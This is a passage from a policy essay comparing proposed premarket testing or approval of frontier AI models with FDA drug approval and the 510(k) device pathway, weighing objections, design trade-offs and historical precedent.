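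The AI Now Institute also declines to say whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks the FDA's methods carry over best to finished applications, where a regulator can check whether a product works for its purpose. For the general models on which those applications are built, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk, and asks at least for clear documentation, including documentation of training data.

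The Institute is more favorable to approval, which it sees as a source of both power and knowledge. Drug companies comply because they can't market a drug without the FDA's consent, and they study how their drugs work because they need evidence to get that consent. The agency has much less power to act once a product is on sale. On this view, a testing duty that left the release decision to the developer would give up the strongest incentive a regulator has. Such a duty could still produce information if the law required developers to hand over their training and test records, as the Gottheimer bill would.

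### The case against approval

One objection is that approval would come too early, because nobody agrees on what evidence would show that a model is safe. *Certified Safe* partly concedes this by listing better evaluations and clear conditions for release among its most urgent recommendations. A regulator that had to approve models before it had sound tests would either refuse harmless ones or certify dangerous ones, and a certificate could give the public false confidence.

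The Institute of Medicine gave similar advice about devices in 2011. It wanted more information gathered before Congress replaced the comparison test, which is still in place. Waiting for better tests is reasonable if someone is paid to develop them and the law sets a time for the decision. Waiting may also be risky. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

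Another objection is that approval favors large, established companies. The AI Now Institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who warned that licensing and other proposed AI rules could lead to "technological stagnation". The Institute agrees that regulatory hurdles at the FDA have hindered competition, and it asks whether a licensing scheme that Microsoft had lobbied for would favor incumbents. The effect depends on the threshold. A rule limited to models that cost more than $100 million to train would not affect most small companies, but it would burden a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up.

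A government can also use a power to approve models for political ends. The June order lets the government help choose the partners that receive early access. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said this could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports his remark and notes that the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and that Anthropic had sued. Published criteria and appeals to a court would reduce the danger, but the criteria in the June order are classified.

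Recent American proposals often stop short of requiring approval. The Great American AI Act draft would have independent organizations audit developers under the Commerce Department's supervision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. The government would then have to justify stopping a model, whereas approval requires the developer to justify releasing it.

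### Design choices and what they cost

Lawmakers could write a testing law to avoid particular failures of the 510(k) pathway, though each remedy has a price.

| Failure in the device case | Possible rule for AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Old predicates stayed usable indefinitely | Reference models expire after a set time | Some full assessments repeat earlier work |
| Small differences could build up unseen along a chain | Every model faces the same fixed baseline or limit | Someone must revise the baseline as abilities and safeguards change |
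| The FDA could miss its dates without penalty | A funded deadline has a consequence when the regulator misses it | Developers or the public bear the regulator's delay |
| Fees came with goals for speed | Taxes pay for testing, or the law fixes a levy | Congress may cut the budget, or the levy may fall short |
| Devices kept their clearance when a predicate proved unsafe | The regulator reopens reviews that relied on a faulty model | Developers can't treat a decision as final |

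An expiry date for reference models would require fairly few full assessments. If a developer releases a model every three months and a reference model expires after a year, one release in four needs a full assessment. For 15 developers, that makes 15 full assessments a year, compared with 60 if every release needed one. Models could still drift within the year, so an expiry date works best alongside a fixed baseline.

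A fixed baseline is harder to choose, because new flagship models soon exceed any set level of general ability. A limit on a specific danger lasts longer. For example, the regulator could cap how often a model with its safeguards on may complete a set of simulated attacks. But criminals may find methods the simulated attacks don't cover, and developers may train their models to do well on the known tests.

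What happens when the regulator misses a deadline may matter most. If the model can go on sale anyway, as under the Gottheimer bill, an understaffed regulator lets models through unexamined, and developers have little reason to support a bigger budget. If the model must wait, developers have a strong reason to support funding the regulator, but a government shutdown or staff shortage could halt releases. Congress would then face pressure to extend or waive the deadline, as it did with food additives.

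A compromise would let the developer release the model only to vetted partners until the review ended. The Commerce Department allowed something like this for Mythos 5 in late June, when it exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement. This compromise would keep some pressure on both sides, but it would again raise Londoño's worry about who chooses the partners.

Lawmakers could also give the whole law an expiry date, so that Congress had to reconsider it. The draft Great American AI Act would end its override of state laws after three years. An expiry date may not lead to much change, since Congress has renewed the device fees four times without changing the 510(k) test. It would be more useful if the law also required an independent evaluation beforehand that answered specific questions, such as how often testers had found a danger that the developer had missed. The risk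 is that a divided Congress might let a useful law lapse.

### How far one case can support a forecast

The history of the 510(k) pathway isn't enough to estimate how likely AI testing is to grow into approval. People study the pathway because it lasted, while temporary rules that Congress quickly replaced get less attention. A fair estimate would need a list of limited premarket duties across many industries and countries, including those that ended or turned into something stricter.

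For drugs, a limited review did grow into approval, over 24 years. The 1938 Act required companies to submit evidence of safety after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required proof of effectiveness and gave the FDA 180 days to act. For devices, the limited check has lasted under the same agency and legislature.

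Supporters and critics of American testing expect it to grow. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says the voluntary framework could be a foundation for more substantial oversight, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses the institutions the order creates, including the classified benchmarks. The order's own history is less clear, because the government's role has grown since 2025 but the final order was weaker than its drafts. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would reportedly have made review compulsory, and a later one allowed 90 days instead of the final order's 30.

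Congress later removed default release for both drugs and devices, so a law that required AI testing but allowed release by default could plausibly lose the default too. The two cases are much weaker evidence of when that would happen, and a serious accident could bring the change forward. It is harder to predict whether regulators would then judge each model on its own evidence. Public anger over the Dalkon Shield helped pass the 1976 device law, which still let most new devices onto the market by comparison with existing ones.
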